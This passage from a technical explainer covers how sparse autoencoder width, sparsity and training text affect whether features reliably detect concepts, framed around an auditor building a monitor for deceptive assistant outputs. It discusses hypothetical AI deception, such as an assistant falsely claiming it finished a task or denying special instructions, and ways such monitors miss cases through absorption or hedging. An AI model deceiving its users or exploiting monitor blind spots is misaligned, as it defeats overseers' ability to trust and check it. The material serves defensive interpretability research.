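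The longer list in the appendix contains some direct counterexamples. The biological weapons feature in the main text comes from the 34M dictionary, but the appendix also includes one from the 1M dictionary for discussion of biological weapons. It lists other 1M features for betrayal and for seeming benign while being dangerous underneath, both close to the idea of a treacherous turn. A safety concept can therefore have some sort of feature at both widths, though the two features may not detect the same texts.

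### Does the rule apply to deception?

The frequency rule comes from concepts that an auditor can count by searching for a word. The word "beryllium" nearly always refers to the element, but text can contain a lie without the word "lie", and most sentences that contain the word are probably not lies. There is no comparable way to count deception, so an auditor can't use the rule to choose a width for it.

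The rule still helps when considering how specifically to define the concept. Deception in the broad sense is common in novels, court reports and internet arguments, so even a fairly narrow dictionary should have features for it. An AI assistant falsely telling a user that it has finished a task is much rarer. The training text for the Claude dictionaries would have contained almost no examples, because it included none of the human-assistant conversations that Anthropic uses to fine-tune its models. Training a wider dictionary on the same text would do little to produce a dedicated feature for this kind of deception.

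A feature learned from human liars might still fire when an assistant lies. Templeton and colleagues found that features often respond to both abstract discussion and concrete instances of a concept. The same features also fire on relevant images, even though the dictionaries were trained only on text. One feature for dialogue and assistants fires especially reliably on prompts in the human-and-assistant format, which the training text lacked. These examples are encouraging, but the researchers chose them because they were interesting, so they don't show how often a general deception feature would fire on an assistant's false reports. An auditor can measure that only with labelled examples of such reports.

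There is some evidence that dictionaries trained on image models also miss rare attributes. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched dictionary features to labelled attributes of birds. Purple underparts appear in very few of the photographs, and none of the four images retrieved for that attribute showed them. The paper attributes this to the dictionary having had too few examples to learn a dedicated feature. This is a single example, and a bird's colour is a much simpler concept than deception.

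Accidental matches can inflate counts of covered concepts. In the same experiments, the matching scores of *untrained* dictionaries rose steadily as their size went from 128 to 4,096 features, because a larger dictionary has more features that could match by chance. This is less of a problem for the Claude study because a rater had to approve an explanation of each feature, but the study reports no comparison with an untrained dictionary.

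### When several features express one concept

A concept without its own feature may still be represented in the dictionary, because, as Templeton and colleagues point out, the model can represent a specific concept by combining related features. If one feature stood for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State, together they would specify New York City.

This affects how an auditor should search. A union of features works if each one covers a different part of the concept. Here it would fail by also firing on Chicago and on small towns near Buffalo, so the monitor has to require both features at once. That lowers recall. If each feature fires on 90% of mentions of New York City and their misses are independent, both fire on only 81%.

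*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) studied combinations of this kind in dictionaries trained on photographs and on Yelp reviews. It notes that sparse features may cover different parts of a concept, so requiring all of them can lower recall. At similar L0, wider ReLU dictionaries tended to need fewer features per concept, with rank correlations of −0.68 for the photographs and −0.40 for the reviews. Extra width may therefore make a concept easier to detect even if the concept never gets its own feature.

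A combination of features might also mistake an honest report for deception. A feature for falsehood and a feature for completed tasks would both fire when an assistant falsely reports that it has finished, but they might also both fire when it truthfully reports that it has finished fact-checking an article full of false claims. The auditor would need hard negatives like this one to tell whether the combination detects deception or only falsehood and task completion appearing together.

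### Where the extra features go

The hope behind a wider dictionary is that its additional features will go to concepts that had none. Training doesn't guarantee this, because it may lower the loss more by adding features to concepts that are already covered. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat the question as one of dividing up a budget. Concept i occurs on a share pᵢ of tokens and receives nᵢ of the dictionary's N features. If Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss on that concept when it occurs, the best allocation makes this sum as small as possible:

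p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …, where n₁ + n₂ + … = N

In the simplest case, each concept is either fully present or absent. One feature then removes all of a concept's reconstruction error, so a second would add nothing. The best use of N features is therefore to give one to each of the N most common concepts, and any extra features go to rarer ones. If frequencies also follow Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item occurs about 1/n times as often as the most common, the rarest covered concept has a frequency proportional to 1/N. Templeton and colleagues tentatively suggest that Zipf's law may be connected to their rule.

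Some concepts, called feature manifolds, have representations that vary along a curve or surface. The time of year, for example, might trace out a circle. Michaud and colleagues trained small dictionaries on points around a circle and found that each feature fired on its own arc. Adding more features shortened the arcs and kept lowering the loss slightly, until there were dozens of features.

A twentieth feature for a circular concept is of little use to an auditor, but it can easily lower the training loss more than a feature for a rare concept would. Suppose the circular concept occurs on one token in a hundred and the rare concept on one in 5 million, and that a concept with no features adds a loss of 1 on each token where it occurs. A feature for the rare concept then lowers the average loss by at most 0.0000002. Another feature for the circular concept lowers the average loss by more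 than that if it reduces the loss on that concept's tokens by more than 0.00002.

How much width this could waste depends on two numbers. The model assumes that the frequency of the ith most common concept is proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on a concept with n features is proportional to n^−β. A small β means that tiling goes on bringing small gains for a long time. If β is larger than α, the number of concepts with a feature grows in proportion to the width. If β is smaller, it grows only as

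N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times wider covers only about five times as many concepts. The effect can be drastic even if only one concept is a manifold. In a simulation where the most common concept was a manifold and the others were simple, a dictionary with 100 million features covered 3 million concepts.

We can't tell from the frequency rule whether this happened in the Claude dictionaries. Between the 1M and 34M dictionaries, the number of alive features grew about 11-fold and the threshold frequency fell by about the same factor. Under Zipf's law, about 11 times as many concepts would then be above the threshold, which is the best case for an auditor. If concept frequencies fell as steeply as in the simulation, where α was 0.5, only about five times as many would be.

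Michaud and colleagues leave the question open for real dictionaries, but most of their evidence is reassuring. The endless tiling occurs when every point on a manifold has the same intensity. When intensity varied, which they consider more realistic, the loss stopped improving after about two features per dimension, or about four for a circle.

They also looked for signs of tiling in Gemma Scope dictionaries for one layer of Gemma 2 2B. If 24 features tiled a circle evenly, neighbouring directions would be 15 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.97. Few features had a neighbour that close. In the 262,000-feature dictionary they examined in detail, the nearest neighbour of each such feature was dead, so these pairs weren't splitting a concept between them. This check would be less likely to reveal tiling of a high-dimensional manifold, where even thousands of features can be fairly far apart.

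Their estimate of α is less helpful. They measured how quickly firing frequency falls with a feature's rank in Gemma Scope, found slopes between −0.57 and −0.74, and took these to imply an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But their formula sets the slope equal to −(1 + α), so these slopes would make α negative and tiling harmless. They also acknowledge that absorption and tiling could prevent the firing frequencies of features from reflecting the frequencies of concepts.

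### Training on narrower text

An auditor who needs a feature for a rare concept could change the training text instead of the width. Suppose a concept occurs once per 5 million tokens, always in medical writing, which makes up 1% of the training text. In a purely medical corpus, it would occur once per 50,000 tokens. If the frequency rule carried over, somewhat more than 50,000 alive features would probably be enough to cover the concept, instead of more than 5 million.

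This works only if what matters is how often the concept appears in the dictionary's training text. Its frequency in the language model's training text could matter instead, and an auditor can't change that. Templeton and colleagues couldn't separate the two, because they trained their dictionaries on text very similar to Sonnet's own training text. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) kept the language model fixed and changed only the dictionary's training text. They started from a general dictionary of 16,384 features for Gemma 2B, an earlier Google model. They used 9,200 tokens of physics writing to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of similar text from a general web corpus, then continued training the dictionary on the retrieved text. For comparison, they continued training the same starting dictionary on the whole corpus.

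To measure coverage, they found the ten tokens each feature most encourages the model to output, then counted how many of the tokens in physics papers appeared on at least one feature's list. At the same width and an L0 of 100, the specialised dictionary covered a considerably higher share of the rare tokens. A second experiment, with a seed of about 4,000 tokens of toxic text, gave similar results. The dictionary's training text therefore affects coverage, at least by this measure. But a feature that promotes a rare physics term won't necessarily fire whenever a text discusses the idea, so the result is only weak evidence about recall.

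Muhamed and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, then removed features that made it rely on gender. On a balanced test set, accuracy for the worst-performing group was 76.0% with general dictionaries and 88.5% with specialised ones. Specialised dictionaries cut to an eighth of the width reached 78.8%, still above the full-width general ones. Retraining the classifier after removing the features reduced the full-width gap to half a point, with 89.0% for general dictionaries and 89.5% for specialised ones.

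They tested one further change, to the loss itself. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so an example with a rare concept has little influence. A tilted loss gives more weight to the examples that the dictionary reconstructs worst:

tilted loss = (1/t) log(average of e^(t × loss))

If three examples have a loss of 0.1 and a fourth has a loss of 1, the average is 0.33, but the tilted loss with t = 10 is 0.86, most of it due to the fourth example. Dictionaries trained this way covered a larger share of rare tokens, and their features fired more broadly. The researchers say this improves recall but reduces precise control over individual concepts, which may be a good tradeoff for a monitor.

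In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained dictionaries for Gemma 2 from scratch on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These explained 15–20% more of the variance in the activations than Gemma Scope dictionaries of the same width, and had features for concepts as specific as infectious mononucleosis. The researchers conclude that the field may need to reconsider building ever larger general dictionaries. That seems plausible for an auditor with one well-defined subject, though explaining more variance isn't evidence that a particular feature is reliable.

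Specialising a dictionary can also make it worse at reconstructing other text. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a general dictionary on United Nations debates. The share of variance it explained rose from 0.70 to 0.85 on the debates but fell from 0.72 to 0.52 on general text. When they instead left the original dictionary unchanged and trained 1,024 additional features to reconstruct what it missed, the share rose to 0.77 on the debates and stayed at 0.72 on general text. An auditor could add features this way without repeating earlier tests, because the original features would fire exactly as before.

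All of these methods require someone to choose the text. Muhamed and colleagues warn that an unrepresentative seed may produce a dictionary that misses relevant concepts, and they mention detecting deception only as a possible use. A seed of lies about products might well produce more features for sales talk and none for an assistant concealing its instructions. An auditor who doesn't yet know what to look for has no seed to start from, so a wide general dictionary is still the more sensible choice.

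## Checking whether a feature has split or has stopped firing

Widening a dictionary also changes how it represents concepts it already covered. One deception feature may split into several, and the auditor can then use a union of them, as in the earlier invented test. Or the wider dictionary might still have a general deception feature that looks just as good but no longer fires on some kinds of lie, because a more specific feature fires on them instead (feature absorption). Absorption is harder to notice than splitting, because the texts that activate the general feature don't include the lies it misses.

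### How one feature becomes several

Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their 1M dictionary, two in the 4M dictionary and eleven more specific ones in the 34M dictionary. The features in the larger dictionaries have related meanings and directions close to the original's, but a text that activates one of them does not necessarily activate the others.

A feature for days of the week splits more neatly. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask trained dictionaries of many widths on one layer of GPT-2 small. The narrowest, with 768 features, has a single feature for days of the week. A dictionary with 49,152 features has separate ones for Monday, Tuesday and so on, and the average of their directions is close to the direction of the single feature.

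A single dictionary can also split a concept between features. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for a feature that fires on words beginning with L and found two, one for capital L and one for lowercase. They detect splits by training a series of k-sparse probes, each using one more feature than the last. In a typical split, the F1 score rises by about 0.08 when the probe gets its second feature and by less than 0.01 for each feature after that. They count any rise above 0.03 as a split. They found more splits at low L0.

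### Does a new feature add information?

A feature that appears only in the wider dictionary may or may not represent something the narrower one lacked. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, test this by copying the feature into the narrower dictionary and measuring the reconstruction error, a method they call stitching. If the narrower dictionary lacked the information, the error should fall. If it already had the information, the reconstruction now includes it twice and the error should rise. Suppose an activation contains a direction with strength 2.0, and the narrower dictionary already reconstructs 1.9 of it, for a squared error of 0.01. Copying in a feature that adds another 2.0 brings the total to 3.9 and the squared error to 3.61.

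Bussmann and Leask added each feature of a 1,536-feature dictionary, one at a time, to the 768-feature dictionary. The table groups these features by their cosine with the nearest feature in the narrower dictionary:

| Highest cosine | Lowered the error | Raised the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or below (657 features) | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 (879 features) | 281 | 598 |

Low cosine similarity was a good sign that a feature carried new information, since 96% of low-similarity features lowered the error. High similarity was a less reliable sign of repetition, because about a third of high-similarity features also lowered the error. The cut-off also depends on the model. Bussmann and Leask call 0.7 somewhat arbitrary, and Leask and colleagues used 0.4 for Gemma Scope, so an auditor shouldn't reuse a threshold chosen for other dictionaries.

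One of the new features fires on the phrase "make sure". Its nearest neighbour in the narrow dictionary, with a cosine similarity of 0.35, is about suggesting, noting and reporting. On tokens where the "make sure" feature fires, the narrow dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the wider dictionary's was 0.29 higher.

An auditor could make the same comparison for a deception feature that only the wide dictionary seems to have. The comparison should use texts on which the feature fires, because a rare feature barely changes the average error on ordinary text. If the narrow dictionary's error rises no more on those texts than the wide dictionary's, the narrow dictionary probably represents the same information with other features, and a union of those features or a k-sparse probe might recover it.

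### Features that combine several concepts

Leask and colleagues found that some features in their wider dictionaries had high cosine similarities with several features in the narrower ones. These features don't fit the pattern suggested by the San Francisco example, in which each feature in a wide dictionary comes from a single feature in a narrower one.

They explain this with coloured shapes. A narrow dictionary might have six features, for red, green, blue, circle, square and triangle, and use two to represent a blue square. A wider dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, and use only one. The second dictionary is sparser, so training may produce it even though it has no feature for blue alone. Similarly, one feature for false medical advice could replace separate features for false statements and medical advice. An auditor would then have to find every such combination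 to detect falsehood in general.

Leask and colleagues looked for combinations in a real dictionary by training a second SAE on the feature directions of the 49,152-feature GPT-2 dictionary. This second SAE has 2,304 features and rebuilds each direction from about four of them. It breaks an Albert Einstein feature into pieces for scientists, famous people, astronomy, electricity, Germany and words starting with a capital E. As a test, they gave a language model the descriptions of a feature's pieces and asked it to pick the feature from five options. The model was right 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing.

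The decomposition is incomplete, since the pieces explain only 55% of the variance in the directions. But the pieces resemble the features of an ordinary dictionary of similar width, which supports the idea that wide dictionaries partly recombine what narrow ones contain. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a complete list of indivisible features, and advise trying several widths on the task at hand. They studied only two language models and no dictionary as wide as Anthropic's. Still, an auditor can easily follow their advice wherever a public suite offers several widths.

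### Why training rewards absorption

Absorption can occur when one concept implies another. For example, the word "short" begins with S, so "begins with S" is the parent concept and "short" is the child. Ideally, both features would fire on "short". But the SAE can activate one fewer feature by building the parent's direction into the child's feature and leaving the parent's feature off on that word.

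Suppose that out of every 100 tokens, 20 contain only the parent and 5 contain both:

| Token contains | Tokens | Features active if separate | Features active after absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent only | 20 | parent | parent |
| Parent and child | 5 | parent and child | child |
| Neither | 75 | none | none |
| Total firings | | 30 | 25 |

This requires a change in each half of the SAE. Let g be the direction of the general concept and s the direction of the specific one, perpendicular to each other and each of length 1. With separate features, the encoder uses g and s as detectors and the decoder uses the same two directions. After absorption, the parent's detector is g − s and the child's decoder direction is s + g. On a token with both concepts, the activation is g + s, so:

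parent strength = (g − s) · (g + s) = 1 − 1 = 0

child strength = s · (g + s) = 1

rebuilt activation = 0 × g + 1 × (s + g) = g + s

The reconstruction is perfect with or without absorption, so the two solutions differ only in their sparsity penalty. If the penalty is λ times the number of active features, absorption lowers the total penalty over 100 tokens from 30λ to 25λ. Absorption therefore gives a lower loss for any positive λ in this example.

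Chanin and colleagues prove a similar result for the L1 penalty, including cases where the child's feature absorbs only a fraction δ of the parent's direction. If a is the share of tokens with only the parent and b is the share with both, the average penalty from the two features is

λ(a + b(2 − δ))

which falls steadily as δ rises from 0 to 1. The proof lets the child's direction grow longer than 1, which many SAEs don't allow. But a strength of 1.41 on a direction of length 1 would make the same contribution, and it still costs less than two strengths of 1.

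After full absorption, the parent's feature has 100% precision, but its recall is 80% because it fires on 20 of the 25 tokens that contain the parent.

Chanin and colleagues also trained a small SAE on artificial data with these frequencies, and it learned the absorbed solution. When they made the concepts independent, the SAE recovered all of them. A BatchTopK dictionary, which has no sparsity penalty, also showed absorption. Its number of active features is fixed, so when absorption keeps one feature from firing, another can fire to help reconstruct something else.

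The parent's feature doesn't always turn off completely. When the researchers let the parent concept vary in strength, its feature sometimes still fired alongside the child's, but at a strength of 0.22 instead of 1.00. In another experiment, 5% of the child's occurrences came without the parent, and the parent's feature fired at a strength of 0.67 when both were present. A monitor that counts any firing would catch these cases, but one with a threshold of 0.7 would miss them.

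### A deception feature that misses one kind of lie

Suppose a dictionary has a general feature for deceptive messages and a specific one for letters that promise a fortune in return for a small advance payment. Because such letters are common online and nearly always fraudulent, training could build the deception direction into the scam-letter feature and stop the general feature from firing on them. The general feature would still fire on forged invoices, false alibis and lying politicians, and a person reading those examples would reasonably label it "deception". A monitor that used the general feature would miss one of the most blatant kinds of fraud. The scam-letter feature's label might mention only inheritances and bank transfers, so a search for "deception" would not find it.

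The risk of absorption should be lower for lies that resemble honest statements. An assistant may say "I have no special instructions" truthfully in one conversation and falsely in another. If the feature for this sentence also contributed the deception direction, the SAE would reconstruct the honest cases badly. Training would penalize that error, which should keep the two features separate or at least limit the absorption.

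Chanin and colleagues give deceptive behaviour as a hypothetical example of where absorption would matter, but they tested a concept that is much easier to label.

### The evidence from spelling

"A is for Absorption" tested whether a feature can identify the first letter of a word. The prompts gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to give. The researchers recorded the activations on that word and trained a linear probe for each letter. They then ran the same activations through the Gemma Scope dictionaries with 16,000 and 65,000 features and picked the feature whose detector was closest to each probe.

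No dictionary matched the probes. The chosen features had high precision and low recall at low L0, and the reverse at high L0. The best compromise was an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. But the researchers warn against treating these values as optimal, because the best L0 differed between letters and was the lowest available for rare letters such as Z.

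A layer 3 dictionary with 16,000 features and an L0 of 59 provides an example of absorption. Its feature for words beginning with S has an F1 score of 0.81 but doesn't fire on "short", even though the model can spell the word and the probe classifies it correctly. Another feature fires on "short" instead. That feature's cosine similarity with the S probe is only 0.12, about a fifth of the main feature's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes about as much to the S direction as the main feature normally would.

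The researchers then checked whether the model uses this contribution. Turning off the "short" feature greatly reduced the model's preference for the letter S. After they removed the S direction from that feature, turning the feature off had no significant effect.

Measuring absorption across dictionaries starts with the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of the letter's main features fires. A word counts as absorbed if turning off one feature harms the model's spelling much more than turning off any other, and if that feature's direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly. For example, if the probe classifies 1,000 words correctly, the main features miss 150 of them, and 60 of those 150 count as absorbed, the rate is 6%.

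The absorption rate was higher in wider dictionaries and at lower L0. Chanin and colleagues found some absorption in every dictionary they tested, including ones they trained for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. They consider their rates underestimates because the test ignores cases where several features share the absorbed direction or the main feature still fires weakly. The test also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the spelling information to another token.

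Karvonen and colleagues include a modified version in their benchmark. In an example from *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), a feature that misses three of ten words starting with S scores 30%, because other features cover all three. According to *Feature Hedging* (2025), the benchmark also reports an "absorption fraction" for cases where the parent's feature fires, but more weakly than usual.

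### From spelling to deception

Spelling is a convenient test because anyone can check the first letter of a word, and the hierarchy has no exceptions, since "short" always begins with S. These same properties limit what the test can tell an auditor about concepts like deception. Whether a message is deceptive may depend on facts elsewhere in the conversation, and two careful readers may disagree. If a deception feature doesn't fire on a message, the cause could be absorption, a questionable label or a model that didn't represent the message as deceptive.

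First letters are also much more common than deception. Every English word has one, and a dictionary has features for many individual words that could absorb the first-letter feature. Absorption needs a child feature like these, and a rare kind of lie may not have one in a dictionary of ordinary width. A wider dictionary might add that specific feature and damage the general deception feature. It seems plausible that an auditor could lose recall this way, but the spelling experiments can't show how often it would happen.

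The causal test is also hard to apply to deception. A spelling prompt has one correct letter as its answer, so researchers can measure how much each feature contributes to it, but no single word's probability shows how deceptive a model is being. The experiments therefore support the mechanism and the direction of the effects of width and L0, but an absorption rate for spelling isn't an estimate of how many lies a deception feature misses.

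### Sensitivity across widths

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* gives broader evidence because its test uses newly written texts and works for any feature that fires often enough. For each feature, the researchers showed GPT-4.1-mini 15 short texts that activate the feature, including the ten strongest examples, and had the model write ten new ones. They did not give it a label for the feature.

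In the Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. The share of texts missed roughly doubled, from 6–8% to 13–15%. At a given width, dictionaries with more active features (a higher L0) were slightly more sensitive. The paper describes this as sensitivity rising "as sparsity increases" because it uses "sparsity" to mean L0. Both trends remained after the researchers adjusted for how often the features fire. The decline with width also appeared in all seven types of SAE they tested.

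Splitting alone shouldn't cause this decline. If a San Francisco feature becomes a feature for Alcatraz, the test uses new texts about Alcatraz and doesn't penalise the feature for ignoring the rest of the city. Absorption would produce both trends, since it increases with width and decreases with L0. But the study didn't check whether other features had taken over the missed texts, so its results don't show how much of the decline is due to absorption.

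Some features also fall far below these averages. Of the 82 well-labelled features that fired on half or fewer of the new texts, eight fired on none. The test may be at fault for three of those eight, because the new texts began with the words that should have activated the feature, so the model had no context before them.

The study's exclusion of rare features also affects the comparison between widths. A feature had to fire in at least 15 passages across 2 million tokens, or about one per 133,000 tokens. It also had to keep firing on at least 90% of its examples after the researchers cut them to ten tokens on either side of the activating one. A feature that detects lies by comparing them with something said 200 tokens earlier would fail this requirement. Together, the two filters excluded 51% of features at a width of 65,000 and 79% at a million, so the study covers a much smaller share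 of the features in the widest dictionaries.

### Matryoshka dictionaries

The Matryoshka design discourages absorption during training. As *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains, the trainer chooses a series of increasing sizes, such as 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000 features. The SAE then reconstructs each activation three times, using the first 2,000 features, then the first 8,000, then all of them, and the loss includes the error of each reconstruction.

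In the example with 100 tokens, suppose the parent's feature is among the first 2,000 and the child's is not. On a token with both concepts, the smallest dictionary can't reconstruct the child's part, so its squared error is at least 1. If the parent's feature also doesn't fire, the error is 2. Absorption then adds 5 to the total error over the 100 tokens and reduces the sparsity penalty by 5λ, so it lowers the loss only if λ is greater than 1. This protection depends on the order of the features, because if the child's feature is also among the first 2,000, it can supply the parent's direction in every reconstruction, and absorption adds no error.

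*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which introduced the method for language models, tested it on artificial data with parent and child concepts. In an ordinary SAE with the same number of features, the parent's feature stopped firing when a child concept was present, but it kept firing in the Matryoshka version. In their benchmark, Karvonen and colleagues also found much less absorption and splitting in Matryoshka dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B.

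Features from Matryoshka dictionaries are still not fully reliable. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) notes that Matryoshka training reduces "hard" absorption, where the parent's feature is off, but that soft absorption, where the parent's feature fires only weakly, can still occur. The sensitivity study found that Matryoshka dictionaries also become less sensitive as they get wider. An auditor who can choose a Matryoshka dictionary has good reason to try one, but should test its features like any others.

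### Finding out why a feature missed a text

A useful first test is to combine related features into a union one at a time and record recall after each addition. If the concept has split into a few pieces, recall rises in a few large steps and then levels off. If many specific features have each absorbed a few cases, recall rises slowly, and a union large enough to catch everything may raise too many false alarms, in which case the probe would be a better monitor.

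Neither co-firing nor cosine similarity reliably identifies the features that belong in the union. One common way to find a parent and its children is to look for a feature that fires whenever another does. *Tree SAE* (2026) shows that this isn't sufficient, because a feature that fires very often can look like the parent of many unrelated ones. This test can also miss a real parent, because after full absorption the parent's feature is silent exactly when the child's fires. A high cosine threshold can also miss relevant features. The feature that had absorbed the first letter of "short" had a cosine of only 0.12 with the S probe, so a search for features above 0.7 would not have found it.

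The missed texts themselves are a better guide. The auditor can sort them by subtype and keep those that the linear probe catches, because the model's activations do contain the concept there. For each one, the auditor then calculates how much of the probe's score comes from each active feature:

share = (feature strength × (feature direction · probe direction)) / (activation · probe direction)

Chanin and colleagues suggest this calculation as an alternative to turning features off. It works at any layer and doesn't require the model to give a one-word answer. Suppose the activation on a missed lie has a dot product of 4.0 with the probe direction, and one feature contributes 3.0 of it. That feature accounts for 75% of the signal and is a good candidate for the union.

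In the earlier invented test, a union of three features caught only 3 of 40 lies about the assistant's instructions, while the probe caught 36. Suppose one feature, labelled "system prompts", supplies most of the probe's signal on 28 of the missed lies. Adding it to the union would raise recall on this subtype from 3 to 31 out of 40, and overall recall from 78% to 92%. But the feature might fire whenever an assistant describes its instructions, truthfully or not, in which case adding it would also cause false alarms. To find out, the auditor has to test the feature on honest conversations about instructions.

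A TopK dictionary can also miss a text without absorption, when enough other features score higher than the general one. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* calls this rank interference. The auditor can check for it by reading the scores before the encoder discards the smaller ones. If the deception feature has a clearly positive score on most of the missed lies, a dictionary with a higher L0 may catch them.

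An auditor can also run the missed texts through a narrower dictionary. If its general feature fires on them, that is evidence that the wider dictionary caused the misses, and the auditor may prefer to monitor with the narrower one. The general feature also needs to be checked for false alarms, because a dictionary that is too narrow can mix correlated concepts into one feature (feature hedging). For example, a feature might fire on every lie about instructions because it fires on every mention of instructions.

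## Choosing the sparsity

After settling on a width, an auditor can often choose between dictionaries with different L0 values. Gemma Scope 2, for example, has targets of 10, 50 and 150. *Sparse but Wrong* argues that an L0 that is too low or too high produces features that each mix several concepts, and that setting it too low may be worse. By contrast, researchers usually treat the choice as a trade-off between features that are easy to interpret (low L0) and accurate reconstruction (high L0), in which any fairly low value is acceptable.

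### When too few features can fire

Suppose that of every 100 tokens, 40 involve only money, 40 involve both money and deception, and 20 involve neither. Each concept adds a vector of length 1 to the activation, the two vectors are perpendicular, and only one feature can fire per token. If the money feature points exactly along the money direction, it reconstructs the money-only tokens perfectly. On the tokens that involve both concepts, it misses the deception vector, which gives an error of 1 per token. The average error over all 100 tokens is therefore 0.40.

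Now tilt the feature so that it combines money and deception in the proportion 0.6 to 0.4. The error rises to 0.31 on the money-only tokens but falls to 0.08 on the tokens with both, and the average is only 0.15. Training therefore favours the mixed feature. Its strength is 0.83 for money alone and 1.39 for money with deception, but a token that is simply 1.67 times as much about money would also give 1.39. A monitor couldn't tell these cases apart. (The arithmetic is from *Sparse but Wrong*, but the concepts are invented.)

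The paper tests this on artificial activations made from five known concepts, with two present on average. One of the five tends to occur with each of the others. A dictionary with an L0 of 2 learned all five concepts exactly. Another dictionary, with an L0 of 1.8, started from this correct solution, but training mixed some of the co-occurring concept into each of the features for the other four.

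When the shared concept instead tended to be absent whenever the others were present, their features included a negative component of it. The paper suggests that a feature for French poetry might contain a meaningless negative Harry Potter component. Similarly, if lies rarely appear in recipes, a deception feature used in an audit might pick up a negative cooking component and respond more weakly to a lie about a recipe.

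A larger experiment used 50 concepts, with 11 present on average. At an L0 of 5, every feature was a mixture, and the features for common concepts were especially bad. The trained dictionary still had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary with the correct features and the same L0. Someone choosing between them by reconstruction error would reject the correct one.

The paper also proves that, when L0 is too low, the correct features are not even a local minimum of the error. The proof requires only that concepts sometimes occur together, which uncorrelated concepts also do, but in the five-concept experiment the mixing disappeared when the concepts were uncorrelated. The difference may arise because the proof leaves out the learned offsets b and c. It matters less for language, where many concepts are correlated.

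An auditor can't easily repair such a dictionary by allowing more features to fire after training. In another experiment, L0 rose from 2 to the correct value of 11 during training, but many features were still wrong at the end. When L0 started at 20 and fell to 11, the dictionary learned the correct features. Raising k in a finished TopK dictionary may recover firings that the ranking cut off, but it doesn't change the features' directions.

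### When too many features can fire

At an L0 of 18, the 50-concept dictionary also learned mixtures, although many of its features were still correct. When more features are active than concepts, the dictionary can build a concept from several features that partly cancel out, instead of using one feature per concept. Many different sets of features then reconstruct the activations equally well, so training does little to favour the set that a person would recognise.

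The same L0 can be too high for some features and too low for others. *Sparse but Wrong* found signs that, in dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, some features were purer at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others were more mixed. This is plausible because L0 is an average over the whole dictionary, and a deception feature and a comma feature may work best at different values.

JumpReLU dictionaries may be less sensitive to the sparsity setting, since each feature has its own threshold. In the 50-concept experiment, their L0 ended up close to 11 across a wide range of sparsity penalties. On Gemma 2 2B, their features were also much better for classifying labelled texts than BatchTopK features at high L0.

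### Feature hedging in narrow dictionaries

Having too few features can also make a dictionary mix concepts, whatever its L0. *Feature Hedging* demonstrates this with two concepts and a one-feature dictionary. When the concepts were independent, the feature represented only the more common concept, which is the ideal result. When the rarer concept occurred only together with the more common one, the feature partly represented the rarer concept too. Its cosine similarity with the rarer concept was about a quarter of its cosine similarity with the more common one.

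A large enough sparsity penalty stopped a feature from mixing two concepts only when the concepts were positively correlated and each could occur alone. In that case, mixing them made the feature fire slightly more often, which increased the penalty. If the second concept always came with the first, the mixed feature fired no more often than the pure one, so a stronger penalty made no difference. It also made no difference for negatively correlated concepts.

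Hedging, low L0 and absorption can all make a deception feature unreliable, but the remedies differ:

| Problem | What happens | Effect on a deception feature | Worse when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature hedging | A correlated concept has no feature of its own | It also responds to the other concept | The dictionary is narrower |
| L0 too low | A correlated concept has a feature, but too few can fire | It also responds to the other concept | L0 is lower |
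| Feature absorption | A specific feature takes over some cases | It stops firing on those cases | The dictionary is wider or L0 is lower |

To measure hedging in real dictionaries, the researchers added 64 new features to a trained dictionary and continued training it on 250 million tokens. They trained an unchanged copy on the same tokens. If an old feature's direction had included part of a missing concept, it should lose that part once the concept has its own feature. The researchers therefore measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones and subtracted the movement expected by chance.

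In tests on Gemma 2 2B with widths from 128 to 65,536, hedging was much worse at 4,096 features and below, and it did not reach zero at any width. A single feature added to one 8,192-feature dictionary fired on stylesheets in web pages. The existing feature that lost the most along the new feature's direction was for "rel", an HTML attribute often used to link to stylesheets.

L0 had a much smaller effect on this measure. For L0 between about 5 and 200, only very low values seemed to increase hedging, and only in BatchTopK dictionaries. This is compatible with the results on low L0, because the test is designed to find concepts that had no feature until the researchers added one. It would largely miss mixing between concepts that already had features but couldn't all fire at once.

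The separate reconstructions that reduce absorption in Matryoshka dictionaries also make their first few hundred or thousand features behave like a narrow dictionary. An auditor who chooses a Matryoshka dictionary to avoid absorption should therefore check its general features for false alarms on related topics. Giving the smaller reconstructions less weight in the loss helped. Dictionaries that weighted each reconstruction 0.75 times as much as the next larger one did better than standard or ordinary Matryoshka dictionaries on several tests.

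### The right L0 depends on the width

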